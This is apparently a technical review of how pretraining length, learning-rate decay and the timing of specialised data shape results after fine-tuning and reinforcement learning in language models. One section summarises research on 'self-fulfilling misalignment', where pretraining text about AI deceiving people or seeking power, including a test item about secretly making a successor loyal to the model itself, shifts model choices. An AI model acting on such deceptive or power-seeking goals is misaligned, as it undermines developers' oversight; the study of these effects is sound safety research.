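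### Chess: predicting the return on reinforcement learning

Artificial arithmetic comes from a small set of rules. Human chess games are more varied, but a program can still check each move. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes models with 5 million to 1 billion weights, pretrained on games from the website Lichess. The models process only chess moves, each represented by four tokens.

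SFT taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. The researchers built the SFT examples from continuations sampled from a pretrained model, so no stronger chess program supplied the reasoning. GRPO then trained the models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct. The researchers ran the three stages at several model sizes and pretraining lengths, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

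The team fitted the puzzle score, measured by pass@1, with the formula

$$R=f(L_{\text{pt}})+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss on unseen games, $N$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function $f$ gives the score when $C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{ref}}$, and $g$ gives the points gained for each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$.

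In a hypothetical example, a briefly pretrained model scores 40 with a reference amount of reinforcement learning compute and gains 5 points each time that compute increases tenfold. A model pretrained for longer scores 50 with the same compute and gains 8 points per tenfold increase. With a tenth of the reference compute, the models score 35 and 42, so increasing the compute to the reference amount widens the gap from 7 points to 10.

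Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score had an absolute value of 0.93 at the lowest reference compute and 0.99 at the highest. The gain per tenfold increase correlated with the logarithm of pretraining tokens at 0.84. Pretraining loss predicted the score after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted the score after SFT, so testing the models only after SFT would have missed part of pretraining's effect.

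The straight-line fit applies only to the part of training before scores level off. On easy puzzles, strong models had little room to improve, and their measured slopes shrank. Within the tested range, the best share of the compute budget for reinforcement learning grew as the budget grew, from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20M model. Starting reinforcement learning from a weak checkpoint wasted compute.

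All these models had the same SFT recipe, but the choice of recipe can also affect the results of reinforcement learning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) trained a 7B language model on chess with different SFT datasets. Training it to predict the best move directly gave the highest scores after reinforcement learning, but its written reasoning then did not match the move it chose. Training it on sequences of several moves gave comparable scores, and its reasoning matched its moves.

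*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also tested the formula outside chess. It pretrained a 1B model on mathematical and general text, then applied SFT and reinforcement learning to 14 checkpoints taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher scores, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. All 14 come from one pretraining run, so they can't show how much the pattern varies between runs. The test also measured only pass@1, which can't settle whether the model learned to solve new problems.

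### What happened to the chess moves

Chess has few legal moves in each position, so the researchers could estimate a probability for every one. They averaged over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle, then tested whether reinforcement learning had simply sharpened the SFT model's choices:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(m\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(m\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is a move, $s$ the position and $\alpha$ a number above 1. With $\alpha=2$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sharpening never changes how the moves rank by probability. The formula fitted only moderately well, and the best $\alpha$ varied widely between positions.

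On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured while the correct move stayed outside the top three. These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 hardly rose for the larger models, and sometimes fell, even as pass@1 improved. For those models, more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than additional reinforcement learning did.

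### Difficulty, the metric and prior exposure

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. A move with a probability of 4 per cent looks nearly absent to someone studying the model's top choices, but the model has a 99.5 per cent chance of playing it at least once in 128 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' standard, the model could already play it. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of solving it in 128 attempts is only 0.8 per cent, so if training made each move more likely, the model would seem to have gained a new ability.

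The length of a problem can therefore determine which side seems right. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 60 to 90 per cent, and steps succeed or fail independently.

| Steps in the problem | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 0.05% | 21% | 6% | over 99.9% |

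The change to each step is the same in both rows. The model only becomes more reliable on the short problem, but on the long one it finds solutions that it almost never found before. This invented example shows the same contrast between short and long problems as the Carnegie Mellon results. Whether combining known steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

The calculation can't explain why pass@k sometimes falls. One likely cause is that reinforcement learning can strengthen wrong chess moves. Another may be that the model stops using some answer formats, since a problem it can solve only in prose becomes harder once it answers everything in Python. Yue and colleagues found that raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its answers more varied, did not close the gap with the base model, so reduced randomness in sampling is not the whole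 cause.

Another part of the disagreement comes from how hard the problems were for each model. Zhao and colleagues found that pass@64 fell or didn't improve on school problems but rose on AIME, which was far harder for their models. Yue and colleagues also tested AIME, but with stronger models that could solve many of its problems given enough attempts. Hard problems alone don't guarantee a gain, as the larger chess models show. Their training puzzles covered every level of difficulty, so many may have been too easy or too hard to teach them anything new.

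The studies disagree less about prior exposure than their conclusions suggest. The Carnegie Mellon models gained nothing from reinforcement learning in a setting absent from pretraining, which supports Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning depends on the base model. But when pretraining included a few simple examples from that setting, the models learned to solve much longer problems there, which contradicts the claim that the base model's pass@k is an upper limit.

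The controlled models are tiny, and each learned a narrow subject. In all these experiments, the rewards were also for checkable answers, not preferences. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models given much more reinforcement learning would overtake their base models. Because Olmo 3's corpus is public, researchers could run a more direct test at a larger scale. They could sort benchmark problems by how closely the pretraining data cover them, then compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in each group.

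## Longer pretraining and learning-rate decay, tested after fine-tuning

In the chess experiments, models pretrained on more data gained more from reinforcement learning. With SFT, however, extra pretraining can make the final model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for when pretraining beyond a certain number of tokens keeps improving the base model but makes it perform worse after later training.

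They fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model. One SFT dataset consisted of the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a set of preference pairs. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was the best base model, but after SFT it scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint at 2.3 trillion, and 2 per cent lower on the ARC science questions. That put it level with a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens. The scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs, but all the checkpoints come from a single pretraining run.

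The drop depended on the task. When the team trained the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with more pretraining, while scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell.

The drop may also depend on model size. Springer and colleagues found no such drop in 7B models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The 1B model's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per weight. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7B model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

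### Adding noise to the weights

Checkpoints from one run differ in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. To remove the difference in learning rate, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and gave each run its own cosine schedule ending at zero.

Their simplest test of these models involves no fine-tuning. It adds random noise to the weights:

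$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ scales the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before training, and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. Noise of the same strength raised perplexity on web text more in models with more pretraining, a pattern the paper calls progressive sensitivity.

Suppose the base model's perplexity falls from 30 to 25 to 23 as pretraining continues, while the increase caused by noise grows from 2 to 4 to 8. The noisy model's perplexity then goes from 32 to 29 to 31. Perplexity followed this U shape in the experiments, and it began rising after fewer pretraining tokens when the noise was stronger.

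Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly, but at a fixed learning rate it produced the same pattern. The learning rate was a reasonable measure of the size of the change, because the distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to it and hardly depended on the amount of pretraining.

A developer would normally retune the fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Springer and colleagues did this for the 30M models on six tasks. Longer pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of web text on four of the tasks, and its performance on the fine-tuning task itself on two. The outcome depends on whether a heavily pretrained model can still learn the task at a lower rate, which would let it keep more of its old skills.

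### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network to show how longer pretraining could cause this. The network maps an input $x$ to $W_1W_2x$, and pretraining trains the product $W_1W_2$ to match a target matrix. Starting from small weights, the network learns the target's components one at a time, strongest first. Learning the $n$-th component, which has strength $\sigma_n$, lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$.

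Noise of strength $\gamma$ in both layers does some damage through every component the network has learned. If inputs have $d$ dimensions, learning the $n$-th component changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

If $2d\gamma^2=1$ and the components have strengths 3, 2 and 0.5, learning the first two lowers the noisy network's loss by 6 and then by 2. Learning the third lowers the undisturbed network's loss by 0.25 but raises the noisy network's loss by 0.25. The network learns weak components last, and they add more loss through noise than they remove.

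Fine-tuning works in a similar way. The new task has the same components with different strengths, and fine-tuning moves each learned component to its new strength but leaves unlearned ones at zero. Suppose a component has strength 0.5 in pretraining and 1.2 in the new task. After fine-tuning, it adds $(1.2-0.5)^2=0.49$ to the pretraining loss if the model learned it during pretraining, but only $0.5^2=0.25$ if the model never learned it. A penalty on moving away from the starting weights reduces the loss from learned components, but the model then learns the new task less well.

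Unlike a real network, this one can't form new features during fine-tuning. The analysis also has no learning-rate decay, so in this simple case more training is enough to make a model fragile.

### Mid-run checkpoints and finished runs

*EvoLM* tested whether a mid-run checkpoint can substitute for a finished model. It compared 1B models that had completed their schedules at 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. All four then went through the same SFT of one epoch on 100,000 maths examples. The MATH scores are for the two easiest levels.

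| Model | Base-model tests | Level 1, greedy | Level 1, pass@16 | Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.43% | 2.75% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run | 46.07% | 2.52% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.38% | 2.97% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run | 49.06% | 1.37% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The finished models led the mid-run checkpoints by less than half a point before SFT and by 2 to 9 points on pass@16 after it. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, the checkpoints' pass@16 fell on both levels, while the finished models' scores barely changed. Someone with only the checkpoints might have mistaken this drop for overtraining.

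*EvoLM* lists Springer and colleagues' paper among the studies open to this objection. But if incomplete learning-rate decay makes a checkpoint worse, it should have hurt the 2.3-trillion-token OLMo-1B checkpoint more than the 3-trillion-token one, which had a lower learning rate. That would hide the harm from longer pretraining, so this objection alone can't explain the result.

The compared models also differ in more than decay. In *EvoLM*'s schedule, the long run's learning rate rose for the first 16 billion tokens, so the checkpoint at 20 billion had spent four-fifths of its training in warm-up, compared with a tenth for the finished run. At 40 billion, the long run's rate was still about 94 per cent of its peak. The test has only one run per model, and greedy scores are below 4 per cent. It is a good reason to distrust mid-run checkpoints as substitutes for finished runs, but a weak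 measure of what decay contributes.

### Pretraining without decay

*Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, March 2026) reached almost the opposite result. They pretrained 1B models on 350 billion tokens and 8B models on a stated 500 billion, though the listed batch size and step count imply twice that. One model of each size kept a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ after a short warm-up. The others used six decaying schedules, which combined three shapes (a cosine curve, a straight line, or a constant rate with a straight-line decay in the last quarter) with two endpoints (zero or a tenth of the peak).

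The team then ran one epoch of SFT on every model, using the Tülu 3 mixture. They tried a range of learning rates for each model and chose the one with the best AlpacaEval score. The final average combines AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the table, "best decayed" means the best of the six schedules, picked separately for each column.

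| Model | Pretraining loss | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, constant rate | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1B, best decayed | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| 8B, constant rate | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B, best decayed | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

The constant-rate models performed worse than the decayed models before SFT but better after it. Their advantage at 1B is only 0.3 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. At both sizes, the best decayed model still scored higher on MMLU. The same pattern appeared in 1B models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, with an advantage of 0.7 points.

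Yano and colleagues also added mid-training to the pipeline. Two 8B models had the same constant-rate pretraining. One then kept that rate through mid-training, while the other lowered it to zero. Before SFT, the constant-rate model scored 52.8 per cent on the GSM8K word problems and the other scored 53.9. After SFT at the same learning rate, they scored 54.7 and 34.5 respectively. The prompts differed before and after SFT, but both models received the same ones at each stage, so the 20.2-point gap between them after SFT is striking.

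Most of the evidence for the constant rate in that comparison comes from the mathematics test. On the other six tests, the constant-rate model averaged 43.0 and the decayed model 43.5. The paper concludes that decay at any stage harms performance after SFT, but these figures support only a narrower claim about mathematics.

### Sharpness

The proposed cause is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around a model's weights. If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $\tfrac12hw^2$, shifting the weight by $\delta$ from the minimum raises the loss by $\tfrac12h\delta^2$, so tripling the sharpness $h$ triples the increase. For a model with many weights, Springer and colleagues show that small random noise of strength $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ is the sum of the curvature along every weight.

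A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp valleys in the loss. If the loss in a valley is $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where a larger $h$ means a sharper valley, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ takes $w$ to $(1-\eta h)w$. When $\eta h$ is greater than 2, each step lands further from the bottom than the last, so the model can settle only where $h<2/\eta$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore lets it settle in valleys ten times as sharp. This limit is exact for plain gradient descent in such a valley, but it is only a guide for language models, which train on small batches with optimisers that adapt the step for each weight.

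Yano and colleagues estimated the trace during pretraining and found it two to three times higher in models trained with a decaying learning rate. Across the seven 1B schedules, sharper models tended to do worse after SFT, with a correlation of −0.709. With so few schedules, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

Released models show the same link with decay. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, were both trained at a steady learning rate for most of pretraining. Sharpness stayed flat then and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed learning rate, forgetting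 jumped at the same point. They attribute overtraining to decay rather than the number of tokens, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Developers often change the data mix when decay starts, which could also affect how a model responds to SFT.

The learning rate during SFT matters too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models at various rates and compared them at equal SFT training loss. The higher the rate, the worse the models did on six tests of general ability. They found that doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubled the drop in loss, so reaching a given loss in large steps changes the model more. They recommend the smallest SFT rate that still gives good results on the new task, though they didn't measure performance on unseen SFT examples.

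Sharpness describes how the loss behaves only very close to the current weights. In the 30M models, Springer and colleagues found that it predicted the damage from tiny changes to the weights well, but changes as large as those in fine-tuning raised the loss much more than sharpness predicted.

### Comparing the two results

*EvoLM*'s decayed models did better after SFT, while Yano and colleagues' did worse. The experiments differ in almost every other respect.

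| | *EvoLM* | Yano and colleagues, without mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens per weight | 20 or 40 | About 350 (1B) and 60 (8B) |
| Model without decay | Checkpoint from a longer run | Separate run at a constant rate |
| SFT | 100,000 maths examples, about 780 updates | General mixture, several thousand updates |
| SFT learning rate | Same recipe for all | Chosen for each model |
| Tests | Easy maths problems | Chat, truthfulness, exam questions |
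| Scores after SFT | 9–18% (pass@16) | 53–55 (average) |
| Better model | Decayed, by 2 to 9 points | Constant rate, by 0.3 to 1.1 points |

Part of the conflict may come from SFT having its own learning-rate decay. A model that hasn't settled in pretraining could settle during SFT, if SFT is long enough and starts at a high enough rate. The best SFT rate for the constant-rate 1B model was $3\times10^{-4}$, the same as its pretraining rate and three times the best rate for every decayed 1B model. *EvoLM*'s checkpoints had far fewer updates to settle in. No one has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit the constant-rate 8B model, which after mid-training did best with an SFT rate of only $10^{-6}$.

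The choice of test alone doesn't explain the conflict, since that 8B model's main advantage was in mathematics. The 8B model had also trained on far more text than *EvoLM*'s models, with a normal warm-up. Both results can be right if decay helps a briefly trained model that gets a short, fixed SFT stage, and hurts a longer-trained one with a well-tuned SFT stage. The two results don't show where decay goes from helping to hurting, or which of those differences causes the change.

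### More tokens or more decay?

Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to the number of tokens, and Rofin and colleagues attribute it to decay. The small controlled runs support the token explanation, because the learning rate ended at zero in every run, yet models trained for longer were still more fragile. However, a longer cosine run also spends more time at low rates. Its last tenth covers 0.4 billion tokens in a 4-billion-token run and 12.8 billion in a 128-billion-token run, so sharpness has longer to grow. SmolLM3 and Apertus support the decay explanation, since their sharpness stayed flat over trillions of tokens at a steady learning rate.

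Some results in Yano and colleagues' appendix suggest that longer pretraining may hurt a fine-tuned model even without learning-rate decay. They pretrained a 1B model at a constant learning rate on either 350 billion or 2 trillion tokens. The longer run had a higher average score before SFT (60.7 against 58.0), but lower scores after SFT on TruthfulQA (38.7 against 43.4) and MMLU (34.5 against 35.9). This is weak evidence, because the longer run also used batches four times as large, and its higher validation loss suggests that the text was different too.

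A cleaner test would pretrain one model at a constant learning rate and split it into two branches at each of several token counts. One branch would go straight to SFT, and the other would first lower its learning rate to zero over a fixed number of tokens. SFT would be retuned for every branch. If the undecayed branches scored worse after SFT as the token count rose, that would show that longer pretraining does harm even without learning-rate decay. The 1B maths experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covers the decayed branches and showed no decline, but it stopped at 200 tokens per weight, less than a tenth of the level at which OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning began to decline.

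## The same data placed earlier or later in training

Developers choose when in training to introduce a particular kind of text, such as code, reasoning traces or examples of good conduct. To test whether the timing matters, researchers introduce the same text at different points and keep the later stages of training fixed.

When a type of text is introduced earlier in training, the model usually sees more of it. Suppose a run has 100 billion tokens, and code makes up a tenth of the text once introduced. A model that starts on code at the beginning sees 10 billion tokens of it, while one that starts after 80 billion tokens sees 2 billion. If the first model does better, the cause could be the timing or the fivefold difference in quantity. Giving the second model 10 billion tokens of code would require making code half of its remaining text, which changes the concentration instead. Moving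 a block of fixed size and concentration to different points in training would separate these effects, but researchers have mostly used other designs.

### Human preferences during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind. The researchers trained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce three kinds of unwanted output: offensive text, personal information and Python code that breaks a style guide. Their most successful method scores each sentence or line of the corpus and puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learns from the bad text, but it is given the "good" marker as a prompt when it generates.

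They also took ordinary models that had trained on 50 or 90 per cent of the token budget and used the markers only for the rest. All the runs had the same text in the same order, and the team retuned the learning rate and batch size for the runs that introduced markers late. The final score for leaking personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

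However, the three models were trained on about 3.3, 1.7 and 0.3 billion tokens of marked text, so quantity alone could explain their ranking. Korbak and colleagues also link the result to the amount of feedback. The models did not then go through the same later stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit of an early start would remain after one.

### Text about AI in the corpus

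Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did add a shared later stage. They asked whether a model that reads about deceptive or power-seeking AI becomes more likely to act that way itself, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
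- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed text about AI, which was 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data and 7.9 per cent of the mid-training data. Repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The other two models trained on the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 1 per cent of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other showed them behaving well.

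The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The team asked every question in eight formats, half of them with the options in reverse order.

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on about 260,000 pairs, both following Olmo 3's chat recipe. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions from articles and similar sources.

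| Model | Base model | After SFT and DPO, no role given | After SFT and DPO, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Bad-AI documents added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Good-AI documents added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent, a gap of 35.5 points. After post-training, the gap was 21.7 points when the prompt gave no role and 28.6 points when it described the models as AI assistants, so between 61 and 81 per cent of the original gap remained. The higher figure is probably the fairer comparison, because the base models' prompts also described them as AI. The benefit of filtering was 13.8 points before post-training and 4.1 or 9.6 points after it, depending on the prompt.

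The bad-AI documents raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the base model, but after SFT and DPO, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 8 to 14 points less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear representation of it.

Random choices would score 50 per cent, so the unfiltered base model had little preference either way. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an option by its position, which pulls the average score over both orders of the options towards 50 per cent. Some of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from the model choosing more clearly between the options rather than from a change in its values.

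Each model was trained once, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. The standard errors, mostly 1 to 2 points, reflect variation in prompt format but not in random seed. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points or more, but it could explain the 4-point benefit of filtering. The team also didn't retune post-training for each model. The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the test is about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. This mismatch may be why the best base model got slightly worse after post-training.

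### Do the documents resemble the test?

For every article question, the team deliberately generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes the aligned choice, with reasons for rejecting the alternative. This is close to training on the test task. All the models also trained on multiple-choice questions during mid-training, but only the models with added documents trained on situations like those in the test.

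As a check, the team wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions that came from textbooks. Misaligned choices on these questions still fell from 40 to 6 per cent in the base model, and from 29 to 10 per cent after post-training with no role given, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the same Claude model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same risks, so the textbook questions were new examples of the same kind. With the bad-AI documents, the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions stayed at 40 per cent.

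Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. When the team replaced the documents with fiction about admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the models did much worse on the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the original documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test questions, although much of the text in stories is also plot and scenery. Adding good-AI documents hardly changed scores on a test of five broad personality traits, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general.

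The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can affect how a post-trained model answers questions about situations of this kind, but much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when using tools or working on a long task.

### Adding the documents late

Tice and colleagues also trained some models on the synthetic documents only during mid-training, and others only in an extra billion tokens after mid-training. The figures are again percentages of misaligned choices on article questions, and the post-trained models were tested without an assigned role. The unfiltered model scored 44.7 before post-training and 34.9 after it.

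| When the documents appear | Synthetic tokens | Good AI: base | Good AI: after SFT and DPO | Bad AI: base | Bad AI: after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Last billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Adding documents late in training changed the base models most, with an eleventh of the tokens used when documents were added throughout. Post-training then undid more of that change. Documents about bad AI left the model about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model when they were added late, and 8 points better when they were added throughout. That reversal could be due to the earlier start or to the 5 billion extra tokens.

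The last two rows have equal amounts of synthetic text. The effects of documents about good AI lasted better through post-training when the documents came in the final billion tokens, which is evidence against a simple rule that earlier text has longer-lasting effects. But the documents were also more concentrated there, making up half of the final text compared with only 1 per cent of the mid-training mix.

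In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same safety interventions, with the same data sources, after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the pretraining tokens. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20 to 60 per cent often gave the most robust models, most clearly after fine-tuning on harmless data. When the sampling method steered towards safe text, starting at the beginning worked better. A later start leaves less time for the intervention, so greater exposure can't explain why it sometimes gave better results.

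### Can more SFT replace reasoning data in pretraining?

Supporters of early exposure often make a stronger claim, that later training can't make up for what pretraining left out. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) tested this with 8B models pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. One model was pretrained only on general text. For the others, a fifth of the text was worked answers to maths, code and science questions, taken from a large, varied collection with short answers, a small, high-quality set with long ones, or both. All the models then had SFT on the high-quality set. The scores are averages over groups of benchmarks, and the benchmarks used after SFT were harder.

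| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Doubling SFT didn't let the model pretrained without reasoning data catch up with those pretrained on it. Akter and colleagues report that doubling added 7.4 points, but they calculate this from a starting score of 26.6, while elsewhere they report 29.9 for SFT on the high-quality set. Starting from 29.9, the gain is 4.1 points. After the doubling, the model still trailed the weakest reasoning-pretrained model by 3.3 points, about 2.5 of which came from a single coding benchmark.

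The models saw very different amounts of reasoning data. Those given it in pretraining saw 200 billion tokens of it there, a fifth of the 1 trillion total. SFT used 4.8 million examples, or about 48 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, the rough average for the high-quality set. Doubling SFT brings that to about 96 billion, compared with nearly 250 billion across both stages for the models that also had reasoning data in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that doubling SFT doesn't make up for the missing 200 billion pretraining tokens, but not that a token of reasoning data is worth more in pretraining than in SFT. The paper also lists one SFT learning rate for all the models, which may not suit them equally.

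The varied collection was better in pretraining, by 9.1 points, but the high-quality set was better in SFT, averaging 45.0 across the reasoning-pretrained models against 31.5 for the varied collection. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs diversity and SFT needs quality, but the datasets also differed in quantity. The high-quality set holds only about 12 billion tokens, so pretraining would have repeated it about 17 times. In SFT, 4.8 million of the varied collection's short answers come to less than 3 billion tokens, a fraction of what the high-quality set's long answers supply.

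The advantage of early reasoning data survived reinforcement learning. After GRPO with checkable answers, the model with both datasets scored 56.7 and the one with neither scored 37.9. On the eight benchmarks reported both before and after this stage, the gap narrowed from 20.8 points to 18.7, although the paper describes it as still growing.

### Scarce data and repetition

An organisation with a small dataset of its own, such as clinical notes, normally saves it for fine-tuning. The alternative, called specialised pretraining, is to repeat the dataset as a small share of the pretraining text and then fine-tune on it as well. Researchers compared the two approaches in 1B models with 200 billion tokens of pretraining, using about 300 million tokens from each of three domains. They tried shares of 0.1 to 5 per cent. With a share $\delta$, a run of $T$ tokens and a dataset of $D$ tokens, the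 number of passes through the data is

$$E=\frac{T\,\delta}{D}$$

so a 5 per cent share means about 33 passes before fine-tuning begins. The table compares the best results after fine-tuning.

| Domain | Reduction in test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to an ordinary 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
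| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, but on proofs they were enough for the 1B model to beat a 3B model that had no early domain data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of MATH rose by up to 6 points. The benefit also depends on how much of the domain the general corpus already covers. In a translation experiment with 160M models, cutting the Japanese share of the other pretraining text from 10 to 0.1 per cent raised the gain from about 2 to 5 per cent.

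Early domain data also reduced forgetting. Models trained with and without it predicted general text about equally well before fine-tuning. The models trained with it needed less fine-tuning to reach their best domain loss, so they lost less general knowledge. Mixing 10 or 20 per cent general text into fine-tuning slowed overfitting but didn't close the gap in domain loss between the two groups.

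Total exposure was unequal because one group had many extra passes through the dataset. The researchers did retune the fine-tuning learning rate for each model and kept training for as long as the test loss fell. The models started to overfit after about five passes of fine-tuning, so more wouldn't have helped. Repetition did less harm in pretraining, where the domain data was mixed with general text. These results suggest that repeated passes work better in pretraining, but they don't show that any single pass helps more if it comes early.

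Introducing specialised data later in pretraining works better when the dataset is very small. With only 30 million tokens of music, the gain from specialised pretraining shrank in long runs as the model overfitted. Introducing the music in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1 per cent share, worked better than any of the shares tried from the start. This late training included 200 million domain tokens, the same number as a 0.1 per cent share of the whole run, so the later start was better even at equal exposure. With only 3 million tokens, even late training repeated the data about 67 times, and the model overfitted.

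The best share also falls as pretraining gets longer. For the full music dataset, a 10 per cent share gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning in runs under 30 billion tokens, while a 2 per cent share was best in runs over 240 billion.

### Code, mathematics and the learning rate

Liu and colleagues studied data abundant enough that they never had to repeat it. They pretrained models with 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, mixing in one of five kinds of specialised text from some point onwards. They then searched for the best SFT settings for each checkpoint and averaged the results over five seeds.

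Only the code and maths mixes made much difference. In the 1B model, the code mix lowered the post-SFT loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and the maths mix lowered it on school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. Mixes of instructions, general question answering and better web text changed the loss by at most 0.002 on any of the four SFT tasks. Mixes helped more when their word frequencies matched those of the SFT data more closely than ordinary web text's did.

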